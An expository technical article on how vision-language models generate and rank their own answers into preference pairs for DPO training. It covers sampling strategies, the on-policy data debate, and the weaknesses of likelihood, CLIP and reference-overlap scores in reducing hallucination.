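# Self-curated preference pairs for multimodal models: how sampled answers are ranked and why the pairs are noisy

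## Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair is a training example for an AI model that consists of a question, two answers, and a label marking one answer as better. Developers use these pairs late in training, mostly to make a model's answers more accurate or more useful. When the question is about a picture, the pair includes the picture. At first, people chose the labels. Since 2024, researchers have also had the model being trained write both answers and choose the better one, using its own judgement or an automatic score. These self-curated pairs cost little, but their labels are often unreliable because two answers from the same model tend to be close in quality.

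*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman on the phone with captions from two captioning systems of the time. One caption reads "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The other reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the picture contains no bench. A preference pair made from this example would hold the image, a request to describe it, the first caption as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one. It would not record which word is wrong or how much worse the rejected caption is.

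Even here, the ranking depends on who or what labels the pair. CIDEr, a standard metric that compares a caption with human-written ones, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54. A developer who used CIDEr to label this pair would have trained the model to prefer the incorrect caption.

### Why the model sees a bench

A vision-language model takes an image and text and answers in text. It usually has a vision encoder that processes the image, a language model that writes the answer, and a network that connects them (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*). Developers first train the encoder on images and, separately, the language model on text. They then align the two with captioned images, and finally fine-tune the combined model on instructions and questions about images.

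The invented bench is a hallucination, a statement in the answer that the image contradicts or does not support. Hallucinated objects are the best-studied case, but models also get colours, counts, positions and actions wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers to 146 prompts. The checkers found hallucinations in 61.0% of the answers from LLaVA-1.5, a small open model, and in 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model. Both models date from 2023, and most of the prompts came from a benchmark whose designers picked questions to provoke errors, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate in ordinary use.

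One cause is that the language model learns from text long before it is trained on images. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a study from Apple (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024), points out that the model therefore tends to favour memorised patterns and the surrounding text over the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues had already devised a test for this in older captioning systems. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning system described a picture as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, but there was no fork. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl, so the error matched the text model's predictions.

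Li and colleagues found the same pattern in four vision-language models from 2023. Between 42% and 55% of the objects that these models hallucinated were among the ten most common objects in COCO, the photo collection that much of their training data is based on. In pictures of dining tables, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside a dining table. Such hallucinations are plausible, so they are hard for any labeller to catch without looking closely at the image.

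### What training does with a pair

Most work on self-curated pairs trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the main model to earn a high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the reward model.

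Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons, under which the probability that someone prefers one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. It then takes the usual training goal: a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best model $\pi^*$ under that goal satisfies

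$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that is very expensive to compute. It depends on the question and not on the answer, however, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the model, its frozen copy and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\Bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

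Here $x$ is the input, which for a vision-language model means the image and the question together. The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$. The formula averages over all $N$ pairs, each with its own $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the frozen copy, called the reference model. $\Delta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely answer $y$ is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.

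Before training, the model and its reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the large bracket comes to 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. Each update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so it also falls if both answers become less likely than they were under the reference model, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

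The formula has no term for how much better one answer really is than the other. The label only determines which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, and swapping them reverses the direction of training. The result therefore depends heavily on who labels the pairs.

### People, a stronger model, or the model itself

The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names manual annotation, data from strong models and self-generated data as the dominant sources of preference pairs, and notes that each has limits.

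LLaVA-RLHF is the usual example of ranking by people. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, sampled answers from their fine-tuned version of LLaVA and had crowdworkers compare them in pairs. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and chose the more helpful one only if they saw a tie on hallucinations. The team collected 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000.

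Another example from the same work shows that ranking fails when both answers are wrong. A picture shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question is about the rider's gender. One model answered that the rider was a woman, and another said a man. A crowdworker who had to rank those two answers could only guess, and either choice would teach the model something false.

Yu and colleagues, the RLHF-V group, gave up ranking for a related reason. Annotators often could not agree on how to rank long answers about an image, because such answers usually have different strengths and flaws. The group describes the difference between two answers as the sum of three things: the behaviour people want, shallow features that happen to accompany it (such as a favourite word), and random variation in wording. Because a ranking mixes all three, the annotators instead corrected the hallucinated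 segments of a single answer. The corrected version became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. They did this for 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each, and about 41% of the corrections concerned objects.

A stronger model can replace the crowdworkers. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4V. They gathered about 82,400 instructions, collected answers to each from at least four models in a pool of twelve, and had GPT-4V rate the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. For training, they labelled the answer with the higher average rating in each pair as chosen and dropped ties. In a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

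Human labels cost dozens of times more than AI labels on all the figures here, although the exact ratio is unclear. The VLFeedback team puts its own cost at $0.004 per instruction, including all ratings. It lists human labels at $0.50 each in one place but gives a saving of about 45-fold in another, which is inconsistent. Sun and colleagues' total for human labels works out at $0.30 per comparison.

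The remaining option is to let the model label its own answers, an approach that began with text-only models. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four candidate answers to each prompt. They then prompted the same model to grade each candidate out of 5, and averaged three grades because the scores varied between attempts. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates became the pair, unless their scores were equal. After a round of DPO, the improved model wrote and graded the next batch, so its grading could improve along with its answers. The first batch held 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. Over these two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

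The model learned to judge with human help, since Yuan and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 3,200 instruction examples written by people and on 1,630 grading examples selected because their grades agreed with human rankings. It gained nothing in mathematics and logical reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) still attributes this weakness to this family of methods. Yuan and colleagues took it as a sign that the training mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. A vision-language model that misreads an image may lack the knowledge to spot the mistake.

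Researchers applied the idea to images within months. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) builds answers sentence by sentence and combines the model's own score for each sentence with a measure of how well the sentence fits the image. The approach is still in use. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the model searches for better and worse answers itself, trains on them with DPO, and repeats.

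Self-curated pairs save money because nobody pays annotators or a commercial model for each label, so a developer with enough images and questions can produce as many pairs as the computing budget allows. Yuan and colleagues turned to self-labeling because, they argued, the size and quality of human preference data limit how far training can go, and a reward model fitted to such data and then frozen cannot improve.

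Another reason applies to vision-language models and concerns the answers more than the labels. Amirloo and colleagues note that most preference datasets contain answers from models other than the one being trained. A rejected answer from another model may contain an error that the model being trained would never make. On-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained, contains that model's own errors. Even on-policy pairs become outdated if developers collect them once and then train for a long time, because the model changes during training.

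### Ranking answers or building a difference

Who writes the answers and who labels them are separate choices. LLaVA-RLHF uses human labels on the model's own answers. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a newer dataset, also uses human labels, but its answers come from strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. A pair is self-curated only when the model supplies both the answers and the label.

Amirloo and colleagues also distinguish ranking from construction. In ranking, a developer takes the answers as the models wrote them and needs some way to judge which is better. In construction, someone deliberately improves or damages one answer, so the label follows from how the pair was made. RLHF-V constructs its pairs by correcting answers. POVID, a dataset of about 17,000 examples that the Apple study also covers, uses corrupted answers instead. Its developers took existing answers from LLaVA's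 training data, assumed they were right, and had GPT-4V write mistakes into them. However, a text-only GPT-4 had written those answers from captions and object positions, and Sun and colleagues report that some of them do not match the image. The corrupted answer should still be the worse of the two, but the chosen one may also contain a hallucination.

| Data | Source of the answers | Source of the label | Method | Size |
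|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | The developers' own fine-tuned model | Crowdworkers | Ranking | 10,000 pairs |
| RLHF-V | Muffin, an open model, plus human corrections | Annotators | Construction | 1,400 prompts |
| VLFeedback | A pool of 12 models | GPT-4V | Ranking | 82,400 instructions |
| POVID | Existing training answers, plus errors from GPT-4V | The corruption itself | Construction | 17,000 examples |
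| Self-rewarding (text only) | The model under training | The same model | Ranking | 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 |

### How researchers measure hallucination

CHAIR, devised by Rohrbach and colleagues, is one of four measures that recur in this literature. It measures both the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object and the share of all mentioned objects that are hallucinated. The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, and only the bench is hallucinated, so it scores 1 on the first and one third on the second. Object HalBench, a related test, calls these the response-level and mention-level rates. CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object, and its scores depend on how the prompt is worded. When Li and colleagues, who devised POPE, asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of its captions with a hallucination rose from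 32.7% to 62.7%.

They responded with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. Half the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, because they are very common, or because they usually appear alongside what the image does show. The last group tests the language habit most directly. Sun and colleagues caution that a model's yes-or-no answers sometimes contradict its longer descriptions. Both measures are still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports POPE.

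Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions about images. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. The RLHF-V group found the grader unreliable because the lists of image contents are incomplete, so they had people count the hallucinations instead. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can also score well.

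LLaVA-Bench in the Wild comes from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA. It has 60 questions about 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches, and scores a model's answers relative to those of a text-only GPT-4 that had the correct information about each image. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses the same images and questions but rates accuracy and detail, so its scores are not comparable with the older relative scores.

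## Sampling several answers from one model

To curate its own preference pairs, a vision-language model has to give at least two different answers to the same question about the same image. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to pick one. How much the answers differ depends on this rule.

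### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it produces the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the model's original probability for token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most probable token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ approaches 0.

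Suppose a picture shows a plate and a knife but no fork, and the model has written "Next to the plate is a". As the next word, "fork" has a probability of 60%, "knife" 30% and "cup" 10%. These figures are invented, but the rest of the table follows from them.

| Temperature | "fork" | "knife" (correct) | "cup" | Two samples agree | Exactly one of two is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 94% | 6% |
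| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 42% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 37% | 45% |

At low temperature, the two answers are nearly identical. Fully identical answers provide no training signal, because their probabilities change by the same amount and the DPO loss stays at $\log 2$. At high temperature, more pairs contain one correct and one incorrect word, but some of the errors differ from those the model makes in normal use. The model samples "cup" almost twice as often at a temperature of 2 as at 1. Across a hundred tokens, such unlikely choices accumulate, and the text drifts from what the model normally writes. Developers often limit this drift by discarding improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

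### One greedy answer and one sampled answer

*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMA, a method that takes 17,000 questions from LLaVA's training data. The model answers each question once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.8, then picks the better answer itself.

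One example is a photograph of an outdoor market. The reference description mentions bananas, apples and a man with a backpack. The greedy answer lists bananas, apples, oranges and a backpack. The sampled answer leaves out the bananas and adds a mobile phone. The greedy answer matches the reference better, but both answers include oranges, which the reference does not mention.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B with sampling temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and report that results improved as the temperature rose. They believe higher-temperature samples are more varied and more likely to contain hallucinations, so they differ more from the greedy answer and give the model more to learn from.

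The detailed scores support this only in part. When the temperature was raised from 0.2 to 0.8, the score rose from 2.11 to 2.30 on MMHal-Bench and from 65.2 to 66.1 on LLaVA-Bench in the Wild. However, the share of captions with a hallucinated object worsened slightly, from 40.2% to 40.9%. The untrained model scored 2.04 on MMHal-Bench and 50.8% on the caption measure, so most of the MMHal-Bench gain needed the higher temperature, while the whole caption gain was already present at 0.2. If extra hallucinations in the sampled answer helped, one would expect the caption measure to improve too.

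The differences are also small, and the table gives only one score for each setting. Two of the scores at temperature 0.4 are identical to those of the untrained model, which looks like a copying error. The experiment tests temperatures only up to 0.8, so it cannot show where higher temperatures start to do harm.

### The same settings with different seeds

SIMA's two answers come from different decoding rules, so they may differ consistently in style as well as accuracy. If greedy answers won more often and also tended to be plainer, DPO would train the model to write plainly even if that did not make it more accurate.

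In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample every candidate answer from the same model, using the same image, question and settings. Only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, changes. They call this deconfounded generation. Because the candidates come from one distribution, they tend to share wording and structure, so their differences are more likely to be in content. To keep the pairs from becoming outdated, the method draws new candidates from the latest version of the model in each of four training rounds, using 4,000 questions per round.

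To test the idea, the RLAIF-V researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the questions from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections. When both answers in each pair were the model's own samples, the trained model hallucinated an object in 10.1% of its answers on Object HalBench. When the researchers replaced the chosen answers with the dataset's human-written ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though the human answers were better and the labels more accurate.

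The group suspects that the model learned superficial patterns from the human answers instead of accuracy. But the human answers differed from the ones they replaced in more than style. LLaVA would also be unlikely to write them, which could explain the same result. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Searching sentence by sentence

Independent samples differ by chance, whereas the method in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, known as CSR, searches for a good and a bad answer at the same time. It uses a form of beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and drops some at each step. Ordinary beam search extends the most probable texts, but CSR scores whole sentences, mostly on how well they match the image, and keeps those with the highest and lowest scores.

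This example uses the picture from the previous section, in which a woman is on the phone and there is no bench. The caption will have two sentences, and the search keeps one sentence at each end. The sentences and scores are invented.

1. The model proposes three opening sentences. "A woman is talking on a phone" scores 28, "A woman is standing outdoors" scores 25, and "A woman is sitting on a bench" scores 21. The search keeps the sentences about the phone and the bench and drops the one in the middle.
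2. The model continues both openings. After the phone sentence it proposes "She is holding it to her ear" (27) and "A handbag lies beside her" (20). After the bench sentence it proposes "She has a phone in her hand" (26) and "A dog sits at her feet" (18). The search again keeps the highest and the lowest, which are the sentences about the ear and the dog.
3. Each caption's score is the sum of its sentence scores. The caption with the phone and the ear has 55 and becomes the chosen answer. The caption with the bench and the dog has 39 and becomes the rejected one.

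The rejected caption now has two hallucinations, because the search continued from a sentence that was already wrong. CSR can therefore produce a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers than two independent samples usually would. But the gap reflects a real difference in quality only if the score is accurate. If the score had overrated the bench sentence, the search would have continued the chosen answer from it.

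The actual search is larger, with five beams in five groups and a penalty that pushes the groups towards different wording. Each new sentence is limited to 74 tokens so that the scoring model can process it. CSR repeats the process for three rounds on the same set of about 13,000 images and questions. Every sentence still comes from the model being trained, but the diversity penalty and the choice of the lowest scores can make the rejected answer less typical of that model.

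### The argument for on-policy data

Sampling from the model being trained is cheap, but some researchers also argue that DPO needs it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, start from the reward-minus-penalty goal behind DPO:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

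The penalty, called the KL divergence, is a sum over all possible answers, and each term contains the logarithm of the trained model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. If the trained model gives an answer a substantial probability, the penalty grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero. The best model under this goal must therefore give almost no probability to answers that the reference model would almost never produce. DPO's loss has the same optimum, so Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO cannot teach such answers.

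Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, reach the same conclusion from the earlier formula for the best model, here solved for its probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that depends on its reward. If the reward is bounded, a probability near zero stays near zero.

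Real training may never reach the optimum, so Yang and colleagues also look at individual updates. DPO multiplies each update by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly. For an improbable chosen answer, this factor shrinks too early. Suppose a typical answer from the model has a probability of $10^{-10}$, which is normal for a text of 100 tokens, and a chosen answer written by someone else has a probability of $10^{-60}$. If training raises the chosen answer's probability to $10^{-40}$ and leaves the rejected answer's probability unchanged, the log-ratio is about 46. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls to 0.01 and the model almost stops learning from that pair, even though the chosen answer is still far too improbable for the model ever to write it.

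The claim that DPO can never teach such an answer is too strong if taken literally. Language models do not normally give any answer a probability of exactly zero, and the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the answer's starting probability shrinks. Raising a short answer to a probability of 10% adds about 0.5 to the KL sum if it started at one in a thousand, and about 2.5 if it started at one in a trillion. A large enough reward could outweigh even the larger penalty. There is also no sharp line between on-policy and off-policy data. Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, but every long answer has a tiny probability, including those the model generates itself.

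### What the experiments show

Yang and colleagues tested the argument with a method called OPA-DPO. They sampled answers from LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4V correct the hallucinations with as few changes as possible. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected answers and the dataset's reference answers, which made both kinds more probable. Finally, they ran DPO on the fine-tuned model. They used 4,800 examples.

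They first measured how training changed the probability the model assigned to 200 heavily corrected answers. Plain DPO barely changed it, whereas fine-tuning followed by DPO raised it considerably. They then measured hallucination on Object HalBench and on AMBER, a benchmark with detailed object labels for 1,004 images. The figures below are the percentages of answers that contained a hallucination.

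| Training | AMBER, 7B model | AMBER, 13B model | Object HalBench, 7B model | Object HalBench, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 31.8 | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 32.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 16.3 |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the rates that DPO reached alone. DPO alone also helped, even though its chosen answers were supposedly unlearnable, probably because the rejected answers were the model's own and training could still make its usual errors less likely. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because the better model also received an extra stage of training on good answers. Part of the improvement also came from mentioning fewer of the objects in an image. The 7B model mentioned 51.6% of the labelled objects in AMBER before training and 47.9%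 after both steps.

The experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues gives more direct evidence about self-curated pairs, because its chosen answers were sampled from the model. After a first round of training, they sampled five answers per question from LLaVA-1.5-7B and built pairs from them. For comparison, they replaced the chosen answers with reference answers from the dataset and trained with the same loss. On Object HalBench, 13.7% of answers contained a hallucination after training on sampled chosen answers, compared with 24.3% after training on reference answers. On MMHal-Bench, the rates were 34% and 48%. A separately trained classifier labelled the samples and was given the correct answers, so the result supports using the model's own answers but doesn't test its own labels.

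They attribute the difference to whether training corrects the model's most likely mistake. In the earlier example, the model gives "fork" a higher probability than the correct "knife". A reference answer might read "table knife", which the model would rarely generate at that point. According to their analysis, training on such an answer does not narrow the gap between "fork" and "knife", so the model keeps writing "fork". A pair of the model's own samples can have "knife" in the preferred answer and "fork" in the rejected one, so that training compares the two words directly.

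*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* reports that, across 500 examples, LLaVA's probabilities separated chosen answers from rejected ones more clearly when GPT-4 had written the errors than when both answers came from LLaVA. The paper presents this as partial support for the view that a model learns less from another model's errors than from its own, but it does not test this by training a model on each kind.

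Other results count against a strict version of the argument. RLAIF-V used pairs written and labelled by one open model, OmniLMM, to train four others, including LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes. Hallucination fell in those models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. LLaVA had more room to improve, since 54.5% of the 7B model's answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucination before training, compared with 19.4% of OmniLMM's. But it still benefited from another model's answers, perhaps because answers from a similar open model are fairly probable under LLaVA, unlike text from humans or GPT-4V.

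The experiments are good evidence that on-policy answers work better for LLaVA-1.5, but not that DPO fails without them. The two 2025 papers tested the claim only on that model, which dates from 2023. A stronger model might already give a reference answer a reasonable probability, which should reduce the advantage of on-policy answers.

### When none of the samples is correct

The main objection to on-policy data is that every sample may be wrong. Suppose an answer has to get five facts about an image right, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. Then only 33% of its answers are free of errors, and both answers contain an error in 45% of pairs. With five candidates, the chance that all are flawed drops to 14%. In practice it is probably higher, because samples from one model tend to share mistakes. For example, a model that misreads a sign may do so under every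 seed.

Yang and colleagues object to RLAIF-V on the grounds that a pair can only correct an error that one of its answers avoids. If both market descriptions mention oranges that are not there, DPO raises the probability of that error in one answer and lowers it in the other, and the two effects largely cancel. They argue that such methods therefore need more data and several rounds of training. Yu, Xu and colleagues add that training reinforces whatever the chosen answer contains, including its hallucinations.

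They discarded a question when all five sampled answers contained a hallucination or when none did. Keeping those questions would have nearly doubled the training set, so close to half of the questions did not yield both a clean answer and a flawed one to pair. This figure includes questions that the model always answered correctly.

More samples or a higher temperature can help when the correct answer is uncommon, but they do little when the model almost never produces it. By the on-policy argument, DPO also struggles to teach such answers. OPA-DPO addresses this by having GPT-4V write the missing answer and fine-tuning the model on it first, but its pairs are no longer self-curated.

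## Ranking answers by computed scores

Once the model has written several candidate answers, a developer needs a ranker to pick the chosen and rejected ones. The rankers that need the least compute are formulas that score each candidate, and the highest and lowest scorers usually form the pair. Each formula measures something that tends to correlate with accuracy, such as the model's confidence or how well the text matches the image, so each has typical cases in which it scores the worse answer higher.

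### The model's own likelihood

The model already computes token probabilities as it writes, so its likelihood is available at almost no extra cost. CSR, the method that searches for good and bad answers sentence by sentence, multiplies these probabilities to score a sentence $s$:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{N_s} P(r_t \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is token number $t$, $N_s$ is the number of tokens in the sentence, and $x$ is the image and question together.

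A sentence scores high when the model assigns high probability to its words. The score partly reflects accuracy, because a model that cannot make out a detail may spread its probability over several words. However, the language habits that cause hallucinations also make the hallucinated words probable. In the earlier plate example, the model gave "fork" twice the probability of the correct word, "knife", so ranking by likelihood puts the wrong answer first. Training on that pair would make the model even more likely to write "fork".

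Length also lowers the score, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a sentence of 8 tokens scores 0.17 and one of 14 tokens scores 0.04. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens would remove this penalty, but CSR's formula doesn't average them.

### Confidence in the words that matter

Much of a sentence's likelihood depends on phrasing, which has little to do with the image. To get a signal that responds to hallucinations instead, *RLSF-V* (ICML 2026) derives confidence from the model's logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. It concentrates on words such as nouns and verbs, where hallucinations usually occur. *RLSF-V* uses this "local fuzzy semantic" evaluation to rank the model's own sampled answers.

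A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this could help. Suppose one caption begins with an unusual phrase that has a probability of 0.05, then correctly describes a woman (0.9) talking (0.8) on a phone (0.9). Another begins in the usual way but describes a woman (0.9) sitting (0.5) on a bench (0.5) that is not in the image. If all the other words have a probability of 1, the first caption has a likelihood of 0.03 and the second 0.23, so the hallucinated caption ranks higher. Multiplying only the probabilities of the nouns and verbs gives 0.65 and 0.23, so the correct caption ranks higher.

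The plate example remains a problem because "fork" is a noun and the model assigns it high confidence. Any ranker based only on the model's confidence will prefer a wrong answer when the model assigns it more confidence than the correct one.

*RLSF-V* reports results competitive with those of methods that use human or AI feedback, using a training set on the order of 10,000 examples. This suggests that the confidence score is a useful signal, but a model can improve even if many of its labels are wrong, so we cannot infer from this result how often the score orders two answers correctly.

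### Similarity between the image and the text

CLIP offers a score from outside the language model. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers trained the two encoders together so that an image and a matching caption have embeddings that point in similar directions. CSR measures the similarity with the cosine of the angle between them:

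$$R_I(s) = \max\bigl(100 \cdot \cos(F_I(x_v), F_T(s)),\, 0\bigr)$$

The image is $x_v$, and $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the image and text encoders. The score could in theory reach 100, but it is often in the twenties even when text and image match. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, measured average scores of about 25 and 27 for images that two sizes of Janus-Pro generated from captions.

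CLIP gives higher scores to text that names what the picture shows, and it can give a low score to a phrase that the language model rates as likely. But it compresses the sentence into one embedding, so a single wrong detail may barely change the score. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested this on a benchmark that involves picking the caption without hallucinations from a set. CLIP picked the correct caption for 22.6% of the images from COCO and 12.4% of those from NoCaps, another photo collection. In one example, it scored a correct caption about a lady and two children with a tennis racquet lower than a version that added a car and a chair. Choosing from a larger set is harder than choosing between two answers, so these figures are not error rates for preference pairs, but the results show that adding invented objects can raise a caption's score.

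Other errors involve details beyond which objects are present. In examples from *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), CLIP gets the positions and numbers of a man and some dogs wrong, though the paper uses these examples to promote a competing metric. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) finds that captions that perfectly match the image generally get low scores if they consist mainly of common words such as "man" and "car". A plain, correct answer could therefore rank below one that names something more unusual.

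*Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) warns against relying on CLIP alone when a caption's errors are subtle and infrequent. This often applies to self-curated pairs, because two samples from one model may differ in only a detail or two.

Oh and Hwang propose a simple repair called F-CLIPScore. It scores the sentence and each of its $N$ nouns $n_i$ separately, then takes the average:

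$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Suppose a correct caption scores 26 as a sentence, with 22 for "woman" and 23 for "phone". A version with an added bench scores 26.5 as a sentence, but "bench" alone scores only 15. Plain CLIP ranks the version with the bench higher. Averaging the sentence and noun scores reverses the ranking, giving 23.7 for the correct caption and 21.6 for the other. On the benchmark, this change raised accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% on COCO and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps. The encoders had not changed, so much of the original failure came from scoring the sentence only as a whole. But scoring nouns separately does not help detect wrong positions or actions.

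Oh and Hwang also used the repaired score to filter LLaVA's early training data, with less convincing results. Accuracy on POPE, the set of yes-or-no questions about objects, rose from 50.6% to 55.5% when they removed 30% of the data. At the four other filtering levels, it stayed between 50.1% and 51.8%, close to guessing.

A learned score may guide a search better than CLIP does. *Scaling Inference Time Search with Vision Value Model* (2025) trained a model to estimate the value of each step in writing a caption. In both GPT and human evaluations, captions from a search guided by this model beat those from a CLIP-guided search.

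### Overlap with reference captions

If people have described an image, a program can check which of the objects they named also appear in each candidate answer. Rao and Rachuri used such a score to make 1,300 pairs for Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. For each question, the 7B version wrote two answers from differently worded prompts. An answer earned credit once for each object, attribute or spatial relation it mentioned from the image's COCO captions. Rao and Rachuri halved the scores of answers under 10 tokens and added a bonus for content beyond a simple list. Scores ranged from 0 to 6, and they dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.5.

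The rules list no deduction for invented objects, so a caption that invents one can outscore an accurate caption. Suppose the reference captions for the woman on the phone mention only the woman and the phone, and each is worth one point. "A woman is talking on a cell phone" earns two points, but its score drops to 1 because it has fewer than 10 tokens. The longer caption with the invented bench keeps its two points and may gain a bonus for the bench. The minimum-margin filter removes only pairs with nearly tied scores. These scores differ by at least 1, so the pair passes with the inaccurate caption marked as preferred.

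After DPO on these pairs, the 7B model's score on a very similar measure rose from 2.49 to 2.75. Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of that gain to longer answers. Across the training methods they compared, average score correlated with average answer length at 0.97. On 500 questions from VQAv2, a standard test with short answers, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%.

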